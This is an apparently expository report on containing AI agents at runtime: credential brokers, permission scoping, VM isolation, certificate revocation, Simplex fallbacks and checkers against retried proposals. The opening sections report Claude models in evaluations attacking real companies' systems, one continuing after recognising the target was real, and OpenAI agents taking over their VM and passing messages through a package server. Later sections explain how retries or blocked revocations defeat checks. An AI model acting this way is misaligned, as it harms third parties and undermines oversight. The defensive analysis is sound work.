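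OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the machines had live internet access, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Their instructions said they had no access. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. According to Anthropic, measures that could have exposed the mistake sooner include checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them.

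Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the tests have since resumed with more controls, including a classifier for real-time detection. The company also introduced rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

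In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a further assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. An operator can't count on a component to notice a missing boundary and stop. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued.

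Sometimes the operator gives a model network access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. The institute found no escape from the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox with the same network access would not have prevented those actions.

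### Keeping credentials in a broker

A credential broker is a trusted program that holds the real keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. For example, an agent that needs to read a calendar sends its request with a placeholder instead of a key. The broker checks the destination and the type of request against its policy, replaces the placeholder with the real key, sends the request and returns the answer. If the agent tries to delete the calendar, the broker refuses, even though the key would allow it. Because the agent never has the key, it can't copy it, and access is easier to withdraw later.

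The key can still leak if the calendar service repeats the request's contents in its reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with keys bound to a particular connection or with public-key credentials.

Agents can also acquire new credentials while they work. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that allows an agent to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The machine may come with an administrator's credential even if the order, price and receipt are all correct, so a check on the purchase alone would miss it.

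Their broker therefore quarantines whatever the cloud provider returns. It checks the provider's authenticated records to see what the new resource can do, and compares that with the task's limits. The limits can cover combinations, so a task might allow a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. If the resource passes, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the permissions again and issues a permit for that single action.

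Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties for this design. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not how many real attacks they would catch.

The proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every new resource and every protected action passes through the broker. This is hard to guarantee on a real network. In the OpenAI incident, the agents found Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, so a broker run by OpenAI could not have withheld them. To stop the agents from using those credentials, the broker would have had to control every route out, including the one through the package server.

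### Narrowing permissions to one task

A broker needs a policy on which permissions to grant, and companies often give an agent every permission its department might ever use. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way to reduce these permissions before each task. A fixed ceiling limits the agent to its department's permissions. A small language model then reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless the company's policy allows that department to do both.

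The small model grants a permission only if it estimates a high enough probability that the task needs it, and the threshold is higher for riskier permissions. In the recommended setting, the thresholds are 0.8 for the highest-risk group, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the lowest. Database access is in the highest-risk group, so if the model estimates a probability of 0.75 that a task needs it, the agent doesn't get it. If the task did need the database, the task fails or a person has to step in.

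Noyan used 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, and kept 100 for testing. The 15 possible permissions were weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, for a total weight of 31. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this weight. Adding the small model raised the reduction to 84.4% and left an average weight of 4.85 per task, of which about 0.5 was unnecessary. But 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes these mistaken removals, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%.

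Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions. The table leaves out the department ceiling, which accounts for the last 2 of the 23 percentage points. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged across the permissions.

| Model and setting | Unneeded weight per task | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
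|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, strictest | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| Small model, recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| Haiku, standard | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| Haiku, loosest | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both. The closest attempt, which used a fixed list to decide when an agent could email outsiders, reached a precision of 0.940 but left 18% of tasks missing a permission.

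The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions had no effect while the small model was in place, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the model to simulate an attacker bypassing it. Without it, the rules cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but they also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For example, every department may read uploaded files, and one rule forbids combining that permission with web requests, so data analysts' agents lost web access even when the task involved no uploaded file. Enforcing the rule only when an agent tries to use both permissions should prevent nearly all of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

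The small model also depends on an accurate task description, so an attacker who can insert text into the description can make a task appear to need more access than it does, and the model will grant the extra access. The department ceiling and the combination rules do not use the description, so they still apply. For an unverified component, an operator could reasonably accept the 23% failure rate and have a person approve the missing permissions. Manual approval would be hard to sustain if the component handled thousands of tasks a day.

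### Moving the checks to a separate virtual machine

All these checks are useless if the agent can take over the program that makes them. Abdollahi and colleagues address this with two confidential virtual machines. The hardware protects the memory of both, even from the host's operating system. The workload machine holds the agent and its tools, while the Airlock machine holds the policy, the real credentials and the log. Trusted firmware gives the workload machine only two routes out, one for files and one for network connections, both leading to the Airlock machine.

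When the agent from the earlier example adds its line, the workload's kernel sends a file request through memory that only the two machines share. The Airlock machine checks the path and writes to the disk. Unlike Firecracker's host, it receives file names, so it can enforce a rule about one folder. For the web request, it checks the destination and type, replaces any placeholder with the real key, and makes the connection itself. It records each new encrypted web connection in an external log before opening it. If the agent takes over the workload's kernel, its requests must still pass these checks.

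The operator has to trust the processor, the firmware and everything on the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel. If an attacker takes over that machine, the checks and the credentials are lost, but log entries already stored outside it remain intact.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the design's speed on a small development board that imitates the protection in software, because no processor with the necessary Arm hardware was on sale at the time. They compared the design with running the agent and its supervisor together in one confidential virtual machine.

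| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Local processing per agent task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Whole task, without the external log | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

Bulk transfers between the two machines ran 51–70% slower than between two processes on one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk, the typical delay rose to 2.5 times the original. The paper's headline figure of under 15% therefore doesn't apply to databases and other programs that save data this way.

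Whole-task times, averaged over 12 tasks with six runs each, rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The external log added another 3.6 seconds. Part of the slowdown may come from the test setup, because the workload had two processor cores under Airlock and three in the comparison. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware. They did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

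Attestation lets an outsider confirm which software the Airlock machine started with, which workload it is paired with, and that the workload has no other memory-based route out. Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation does not show that the agent is honest, or that the measured software stays uncompromised after it starts. They also don't cover misuse of services the policy allows, and they can't rule out every covert timing channel.

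Airlock would have helped with only part of what went wrong in 2026. It would have kept the network policy in force when OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around their containers. But the package server was a permitted destination, so 1,200 agents, each with its own Airlock machine, could still have left messages for one another there. The log would have shown their connections to the server but not the messages. In Anthropic's case, a mistaken policy that allowed internet access would have passed attestation unless somebody had compared it with the intended policy.

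## How a revocation reaches a running component

A broker or sandbox can act on a certificate's withdrawal only after it receives notice. Until then, the component keeps every permission it had. The delay depends on a chain of steps, several of which happen far from the machine that runs the component.

### From the decision to the first refused request

Suppose a certifier withdraws the certificate of an agent that manages calendars through a credential broker.

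1. The issuer of the certificate, in this case the certifier, decides to withdraw it and signs a record of the decision.
2. The issuer publishes the new status, perhaps in a list of revoked certificates that it updates every ten minutes.
3. The runtime learns of the change from a message or by fetching the list, say every five minutes.
4. The runtime invalidates its local copies of the old status. The broker might reuse a "valid" answer for a minute to avoid looking it up for every request.
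5. The agent sends another request, the broker's check fails, and the broker refuses.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 can take up to 10, 5 and 1 minutes, so the agent may keep working for up to 16 minutes after the decision and handle 1,920 requests at two a second. Step 1 can take days if a committee has to meet. If the runtime relies on a message in step 3 and the network loses it, the delay has no limit. An attacker on the network can also replay an old list that still carries a valid signature, so the runtime should reject any list that has expired or is older than the one it holds.

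A component that the runtime checks only at start-up never reaches step 5. Metere's loader and McCann's gate both have this gap. A model server can run for months after loading its weights, and a revocation issued in that time has no effect until the server restarts. An operator can limit the delay to a day by restarting the server every night and checking the revocation list at each start, though this is crude.

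The refusal in step 5 also applies only to new requests. Work that the broker accepted earlier may still take effect.

### Four ways to limit the delay

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares four revocation methods using an analogy from processor design. Each processor core keeps local copies of data from main memory and must discard a copy when another core changes the original. An agent's permission is likewise a local copy of the issuer's record. Parakhin calculates how many operations the agent can carry out between the revocation and when it loses the permission, then checks the results in a simulation where one agent performs 100 operations per time step, or tick.

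| Method | Most unauthorised operations | Result in the simulation | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notice | Rate × network delay | 500 | Network delay of 5 ticks |
| Check on use | Rate × (network delay + check delay) | 2,400 | Network delay of 1 tick, check delay of 23 |
| Lease | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 | Lifetime of 60 ticks |
| Operation budget | *n* | 50 | *n* = 50 |

With a push notice, the issuer sends a message to every runtime that holds the permission. This is fast, but the bound on revocation time holds only if the message arrives. If an agent is offline, the issuer either hangs waiting for its acknowledgement or stops waiting and leaves the agent with its permission.

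With checks on use, the runtime checks with the issuer whether the permission is still valid. The check delay in the formula is the longest time the runtime reuses an earlier answer. Checking before every operation removes this delay but makes each operation wait for a reply. The figure of 2,400 also makes this method look slightly better than it should in comparison with push, because Parakhin used a network delay of 1 tick here and 5 ticks for push. With 5 ticks for both, it would be 2,800.

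A lease is a permission that lapses unless the runtime renews it. To revoke it, the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal, so no message has to get through. The delay is longest when the revocation comes just after a renewal. If revocations come at random moments, the average delay is about half the bound, or 3,000 operations with these settings. The component must not be able to change the lease's clock. The clock should start when the runtime sends the renewal request, because an attacker could otherwise extend the lease by delaying the reply.

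An operation budget lets the agent perform *n* operations before it has to ask for more. If the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes the permission, it can perform at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works. With a 60-second lease, by contrast, a person who makes one request a second could perform about 60 unauthorised operations, while a service that makes 10,000 requests a second could perform about 600,000.

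### What the budget's bound leaves out

Parakhin puts the overhead of a budget at 2% for *n* = 50 and 10% for *n* = 10, but these figures are the shares of operations that trigger a renewal, and the share of time lost can be much higher. At 100 operations per tick, the agent uses up a budget of 50 in half a tick. If a renewal takes one tick and the agent waits for it, the agent spends two thirds of its time waiting. To avoid the wait, it would have to request a renewal while it still had 100 operations left. With a budget of 100, it could then hold up to 200 operations when revoked. If an operator wants full speed, the bound on operations after revocation therefore grows with the operation rate and the network delay, as it does for push.

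The bound also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with a budget of 50 for each of six permissions can perform 300 unauthorised operations. If it has passed all six permissions to four helpers, each with fresh budgets, the five can together perform 1,500. The issuer can limit the total by deducting each helper's budget from the agent's.

Something other than the agent has to count how much of its budget the agent has used. A broker can do this if every request passes through it. If two servers accept the same permission and count separately, the agent can use the budget twice.

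A count of operations is also a poor measure of harm, since deleting a database may take only one operation. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the *n* most damaging operations. For irreversible actions, *n* should be 1, which means a check before each use.

The evidence for all four bounds is limited. Parakhin, who works at the identity-management company Okta, wrote the paper alone and tested the methods only in simulation, with at most ten agents. In the fast scenario, the agent's behaviour is fixed and the results match the formulas exactly. This match shows that the program implements the formulas correctly, but it is little evidence of how the methods would perform on real networks, which lose messages.

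The ranking changes in Parakhin's other two scenarios. In the second, ten slow agents in a bank share permissions down a chain of three levels. Push allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, leases 29.9, budgets 32.3 and checks on use 35.3, so budgets had no advantage. In the third, the agents suddenly speed up and a monitor revokes their permissions. Checks on use allowed 10.8 unauthorised operations, budgets 16 and push 108. Parakhin reports that leases allowed 184 times as many as budgets, but the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease could expire.

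An operator can combine these methods, and the tightest limit that still works will apply. A push notice normally delivers the revocation quickly, and a lease or a budget limits the damage if the notice doesn't arrive. The choice between a lease and a budget depends on how harm grows. A budget suits an agent that sends payments, because each operation can add to the harm. For a rover, harm grows with time and distance, so a lease is the better choice. At 1 metre per second, a one-second lease lets the rover travel another metre, whether its network issues ten commands or a thousand.

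### When the issuer cannot be reached

If a renewal request gets no answer, the runtime can't determine whether the network is down, the issuer has failed, or an attacker is blocking the messages. It still has to decide whether to let the component continue.

One reason to keep a component running when a status check gets no answer is that networks and servers fail far more often than certifiers revoke certificates. A runtime that stops components whenever this happens will mostly stop ones that are still certified. Stopping at every unanswered check also makes the issuer a single point of failure. If a thousand hospitals depend on one status server, an attacker who overloads that server can shut down the component in all of them at once.

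If a runtime keeps a component running when it can't check for a revocation, an attacker can keep the component in use by blocking the revocation messages. An attacker who has taken over the component, or who profits from its faults, has a strong reason to do this. The argument for stopping the component is that revocation would otherwise protect against accidents but not against these attackers, who are the most important people to stop.

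A bounded grace period is a compromise. Suppose a lease lasts 10 minutes, the runtime renews it every 5, and the component may run for another 20 minutes after it lapses. An outage shorter than 5 minutes has no effect, and one shorter than 25 minutes doesn't stop the component. An attacker who blocks every message can keep a revoked component running for at most 30 minutes.

The grace period has to run from the last confirmed status. If each failed attempt or restart begins a new one, the component can run indefinitely. The runtime can also narrow the component's permissions during the grace period, for example by letting the calendar agent read appointments but not delete them. When a lease covers thousands of machines, the issuer should spread out the expiry times so that a long outage doesn't switch them all to the conservative path at once.

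The right length for the grace period depends on how good the conservative path is. The rover in its corridor needs little or no grace period. A hospital, by contrast, might use a model to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, with a conservative path of reading them in order of arrival. Stopping the model at every network fault could delay treatment, so a grace period of some hours may be safer.

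The issuer has a similar problem, since silence from the runtime doesn't show that the component has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that the system report such a case as "indeterminate" and never count a timeout as a successful shutdown. Leases help here too, because once the lease, the grace period and a margin for clock error have passed, the issuer knows that an intact runtime will refuse new requests, even if it never acknowledged the revocation.

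The issuer can also let other servers distribute its signed status records, so that it is less of a bottleneck. Those servers can't forge a record without the issuer's key. They can withhold a new record, but an expiry date on each record limits how long a component will accept the old one.

### Web certificates as a precedent

Browsers have had the same problem for decades. A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and its issuer has to revoke it if somebody steals the matching private key. Browser makers and issuers have tried versions of push, checks on use and leases at a scale of billions of users.

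Browsers started with revocation lists, which grew too large to download while a user waited for a page. Online status checks (OCSP) let the browser check one certificate at a time, but they slowed pages down and revealed to the issuer which sites people visited. Browsers also generally accepted a certificate if the check got no response, because an outage at a large issuer would otherwise have blocked every site that used its certificates. In 2012, when Chrome was dropping these checks, the Google engineer Adam Langley compared them to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept a connection to misuse a stolen key can usually block the status check too.

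Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, closed its online status service in August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. The same year, Mozilla turned on CRLite for desktop users of Firefox. CRLite compresses the revocation data for publicly trusted certificates into files small enough for the browser to download in advance. The browser checks its local copy, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking one request. But an attacker who blocks the updates for days can still leave the browser with old data.

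Issuers are also moving towards leases. Since 15 March 2026, industry rules have limited new public certificates to 200 days, down from 398. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt began offering all its users certificates that last about six days. The rules don't require issuers to provide revocation information for such short-lived certificates, because the certificates expire about as soon as news of a revocation would have spread.

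Short certificate lifetimes depend on automatic renewal, and DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024 showed how many organisations lacked it. DigiCert, a large issuer, found that one of its checks of who controlled a domain had left out an underscore that the rules required. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, said they couldn't replace theirs in time, and one obtained a temporary restraining order from a US court. DigiCert allowed exceptional cases until 3 August, four days after the original deadline. The delay arose before the revocations took effect, so distributing them faster would not have helped.

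An operator of AI components can adopt the short lifetime of the six-day certificate without repeating the certifier's tests every six days. The certifier issues a long-lived certificate that records the evidence, and a server grants short-lived permissions while that certificate remains valid. To renew a permission, a program checks that the certificate hasn't been withdrawn, which takes milliseconds. The DigiCert case suggests that the operator should also rehearse losing a certificate. If the conservative path can't take over at short notice, the operator will press the certifier to delay the revocation.

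### Revoked keys and firmware in attestation

Attestation relies on keys and firmware that may themselves need revoking. A processor or GPU signs its evidence with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and a verifier on another machine decides whether to accept the evidence. An attacker may extract one chip's key, or researchers may find a flaw in firmware that runs on millions of chips. The three main manufacturers handle such revocations differently.

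For its confidential-computing features, Intel publishes a revocation list for chip certificates and a signed table that rates each firmware level, for example as "up to date", "out of date" or "revoked". The verifier compares the chip's evidence with both. Each table gives a date by which Intel will issue the next one. If that date has passed, Intel's verification library reports this and leaves the program that called it to decide whether to continue or stop.

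AMD processors derive their signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of their firmware, and older firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. Old firmware therefore can't pass a verifier's minimum-version check by reporting a higher number. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode, the lowest level of a processor's own software, onto several generations of its chips. The fix included firmware updates that let customers confirm by attestation that a machine had the patch.

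The verifier for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs queries an NVIDIA server for the status of the GPU's certificate and of the certificates for the driver and firmware reference measurements. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, and its verification software has a setting to accept certificates that are on hold.

None of these measures stops the chip, which keeps running the same model on the same firmware. The verifier rejects the next evidence the machine sends, but a client that checked the machine's attestation a month ago and has kept its encrypted connection open will not detect the revocation. The operator can fix this by giving the machine credentials that expire and requiring fresh evidence to renew them. A revoked key or firmware version then ends the machine's access at the next renewal.

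A manufacturer also has to discover that a key was stolen before revoking it. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory modules. An attacker with such a key can sign convincing evidence about software that never ran on the chip. Intel does not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. An operator who rents machines from an unfamiliar provider should therefore give little weight to a key's absence from the revocation list.

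### Who withdraws a certificate in the EU

For some AI systems, the certificate will come from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, *Article 44* requires it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the fault. The exception is when the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available. Certificates last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and up to five for AI in products covered by EU product law.

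The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 44, which is in a different part of the same chapter, but a notified body can hardly find that a system has stopped meeting requirements that are not yet in force. Even after those dates, few systems will have such a certificate. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that the regulation mentions as currently involving notified bodies, so most other Annex III systems will have no certificate to withdraw.

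After a withdrawal, the notified body must inform the national authority that oversees it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. A certificate withdrawn over missing documents might not meet that condition. The Commission's *Article 83* page describes a slower route for formal faults such as a missing declaration of conformity. The market authority first gives the provider time to fix the fault, and restricts or withdraws the system if the fault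 persists.

A notified body can also lose its authority to certify. It then has 10 days to tell the providers concerned, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. An agent that makes one request a second would make 864,000 requests in that time. The national authority has three months to report on how the change affects the certificates the body has issued.

All these duties fall on organisations. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, but none of these articles requires the system to check the status of its certificate or to stop by itself when the certificate ends. Some of the delay is deliberate, because a deadline for corrections and a right of appeal protect the provider from a hasty decision. An automatic stop at the first suspicion would bypass these protections. Once the decision is final, though, there is little reason to wait for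 someone to read the notice before stopping the system.

### Machine-readable authorisations

Saparning's proposal for licensing high-risk AI would make the certificate machine-readable. Assessors score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. A deployment passes only if every score reaches the threshold for the deployment's country and field. This rule makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk, but Saparning defines the score the opposite way. The certificate lists the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and the revocation status. The issuer publishes revocations in a public log and through an interface that hospitals, insurers and regulators can query.

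Saparning writes that authorisation is "automatically suspended or revoked" when a system's scores fall below the thresholds. This automatically changes the system's legal status, but it does not stop a running program. An operator who carried on would lose insurance cover and breach contracts, which gives a company a strong incentive to stop. The control score covers shutdown mechanisms, so an approved deployment should have some way to stop, but the proposal specifies no program that would read the revocation and trigger the shutdown. The proposal has also not been implemented or trialled.

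Neither Article 44 nor Saparning's proposal requires a running system to react automatically to a revocation. An operator can make it do so by having the runtime check the public log each time it renews a lease. For a certificate under the AI Act, the operator would need a contract requiring the provider or the notified body to publish a signed status record, because the Act's articles on withdrawal don't require one.

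The record would need to carry more than "valid" or "revoked", since a notified body may restrict a certificate instead of withdrawing it. If a certifier lowered the rover's permitted speed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second, the runtime would have to read the new limit and pass it to the safe machine, which could then cap the network's commands without stopping the rover. A suspension also needs its own entry, because the notified body may lift it later without requiring new tests. Until then, the runtime should block the component's effects as it would after a revocation.

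## Switching to the conservative path

When the runtime stops accepting a component's commands, another program has to take over, often while the controlled machine is moving. Control engineers have studied this handover since the 1990s under the name Simplex architecture.

### The Simplex architecture

*The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades* (Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, 1998) describes the design, which is meant to let engineers replace a controller while the machine keeps running, even if the new controller contains mistakes. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a safe controller that is simple enough to verify, and a monitor that decides which controller's commands reach the motors. The monitor must also be verified, because a wrong decision would defeat the design.

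Sha explained the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. She can run the fast program first and then run the slow one on its output. The slow program makes a single quick pass if the list is already in order, and sorts it properly if it isn't. As long as she also checks that no items have gone missing, only the speed depends on the unproven program.

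On a physical machine, the switch can come too late. A pendulum that has tilted too far will fall whichever controller is running, so the monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. The machine's state is the set of positions and speeds that determine how it will move next. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the machine within its safety limits and bring it somewhere it can stay. A better safe controller can recover from more states, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

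### When a withdrawal can take effect at once

A revocation can arrive at any moment. Suppose it reaches the runtime when the machine is in state *x*, and the safe controller's first command takes effect after a delay *d*, which includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the time to decide, and the time to switch. During this delay, the AI component still controls the machine. Because it is unverified, the engineer has to assume it will send the worst commands the hardware accepts.

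Let *R* be the recoverable region, and let *R*(*d*) be the set of states from which the machine stays safe and inside *R* throughout the delay *d*, whatever the component commands. An immediate withdrawal is safe if and only if the current state *x* is in *R*(*d*).

- If *x* is in *R*(*d*), the machine is still in *R* when the safe controller takes over, so the safe controller can recover it.
- If *x* is outside *R*(*d*), some sequence of commands will break a safety limit or take the machine out of *R* before the safe controller can act.

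Since nobody knows when certification will be withdrawn, the component must stay inside *R*(*d*) whenever it has control. An operator can't add this property on the day of the withdrawal.

For a rover driving towards a wall at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a*, the condition is roughly

distance to the wall ≥ *v* × *d* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The first term is the distance the rover covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. If the rover brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the delay is 0.2 seconds, it needs 0.45 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2.85 metres from 3 metres per second. The formula holds only if the component can't speed the rover up during the delay, so a trusted program has to cap the speed.

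The time a revocation notice takes to reach the machine is not part of *d*. A late notice leaves an uncertified component in control for longer, but if the monitor has enforced the condition, the machine is still recoverable when the notice arrives.

In some tasks, there are points at which the safe controller can't safely take over. If an automated car's safe controller can only brake, for example, it can't safely take over halfway through overtaking a lorry. The designer has to give the safe controller a way to finish the manoeuvre or prevent the AI component from starting it.

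### The pendulum

The pendulum rig that Nesti and colleagues built has a calculated boundary of this kind. The rig's state is four numbers: the angle of the pole, the angle of the motor arm that carries it, and how fast each angle is changing. The neural controller runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the safe controller and monitor run under a real-time operating system in another.

No formula gives the exact recoverable region, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the upright position. The monitor calculates an instability index, **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where **x** is the list of four numbers and *P* is a four-by-four matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. They used optimisation to choose the *P* that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible within the region. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 on the ellipsoid's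 surface.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches the motor to the safe controller, and it switches back to the network only after the index has fallen below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. Since the index grows with the square of the distance from the centre, a value of 0.1 lies about 32% of the way to the surface. If only the pole's tilt mattered and the surface were at 10 degrees, the network would regain control at about 3.2 degrees.

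The monitor also switches when the network's commands arrive late. The slowest command measured barely met its deadline, so the monitor might take control from a slightly slower network even if that network was balancing the pendulum well.

By the condition derived above, switching when the index reaches 1 is too late, because the network can push the state further out before the switch takes effect. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and say that guaranteeing stability requires the monitor to predict the state one step ahead and check the prediction. They left the prediction out because processor time was limited, the ellipsoid is a cautious approximation, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

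The gap between the ellipsoid and the true boundary is therefore what protects the pendulum during the delay, and nobody has measured its width. Nesti and colleagues simulated the safe controller from a grid of starting points on the ellipsoid's surface, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and it recovered from every point. They note that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee. The simulations are reasonable evidence that the gap exists, but they don't show that it is wide enough for the worst command the network could send.

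Adding revocation to this design would be fairly easy. The monitor could treat a revocation as if the index had reached 1, but it would have to disable the automatic return to the network. Otherwise the network would regain control as soon as the safe controller steadied the pole.

### The rover

The rover's monitor uses the three distance zones, whose sizes Nesti and colleagues set by experiment rather than by calculating a recoverable region. Both of the rover's virtual machines run Linux because the available drivers and robotics software need it. The safe machine has no internet access and few background services, but confidence in its timing depends more on measurement than it does for the pendulum. In 3,000 measurements, the safe machine consistently finished within the 100-millisecond cycle.

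To test the front zones, Nesti and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second and drove it at a wall. The zones slowed the rover in stages, and it stopped before hitting the wall. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the rover during a normal run, and the safe machine triggered a stop within one cycle.

They deliberately made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this safe because the network's output can't exceed 1 metre per second. But their simulated attack removed that limit, and the one run the rover completed under attack is weak evidence that the side zones would prevent a collision at 2 metres per second.

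The simulated attack was also mild. Nesti and colleagues added a setting that multiplies the network's output and changed it over the internet connection, and they concede this might not be a proper cyberattack. An intruder who controlled the Linux machine could send any command, including sudden turns towards a wall.

### Repeated proposals

Some monitors check each proposed action instead of the machine's state. After a refusal, the component can propose another action. Planners and language-model agents routinely do this, which makes the monitor weaker than its error rate suggests.

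Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions. If a component makes *k* unsafe proposals and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

This is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. The component doesn't have to be malicious, since retrying after each refusal is enough.

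The chance that at least one of *k* proposals wrongly gets through depends on how the checker's errors are related. If the checker errs on either all the proposals or none, the chance stays at 5%. If it never errs on more than one, the chance is *k* × 5%, so one of twenty proposals is certain to get through. For an agent that rewords a refused request and sends it to the same checker, the chance is probably between these two values.

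An operator can limit the number of proposals and tighten the check. With at most ten proposals and a 0.5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one error is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But a stricter check refuses more harmless actions. The component must also be unable to reset the count by starting a new session.

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy. Before examining any proposal, the checker computes the set of actions it classifies as safe in the current situation, and it then accepts only actions in that set. If there is a 1% chance that the set contains any unsafe action, the component has at most a 1% chance of getting an unsafe action through at that step, even if it makes a thousand proposals or has access to the full set.

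Suppose the rover's laser measures 1 metre to the wall, with an error of at most 10 centimetres. The wall could be as close as 0.9 metres, so the checker has to use that distance. With the delay and braking figures from the earlier example, any speed up to about 1.5 metres per second is safe at 0.9 metres. The checker therefore rejects every request from the network to drive at 2 metres per second.

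A calculation like this is deterministic, so the remaining risk comes from the measurements and the design of the fallback. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of a safety violation over a whole run is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the checker considers and η is the chance that the design-time safety argument fails. Γ is easy to underestimate. If a machine has 13 independent measurements, each with a 95% confidence range, the chance that all 13 ranges contain the true values is only 51%.

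The proof also assumes that:

- the component has no way to act except through the checker
- the component's own claims can't loosen the check, for instance by waiving it when the component reports high confidence
- the fallback works whenever the checker hands over to it
- a single checker controls all the actions

Many hosted agents would fail the last condition because they act through several tools, each with its own check. Wan and colleagues say their calculation would have to be redone for such a system. Their paper is still marked as a draft and reports no experiments.

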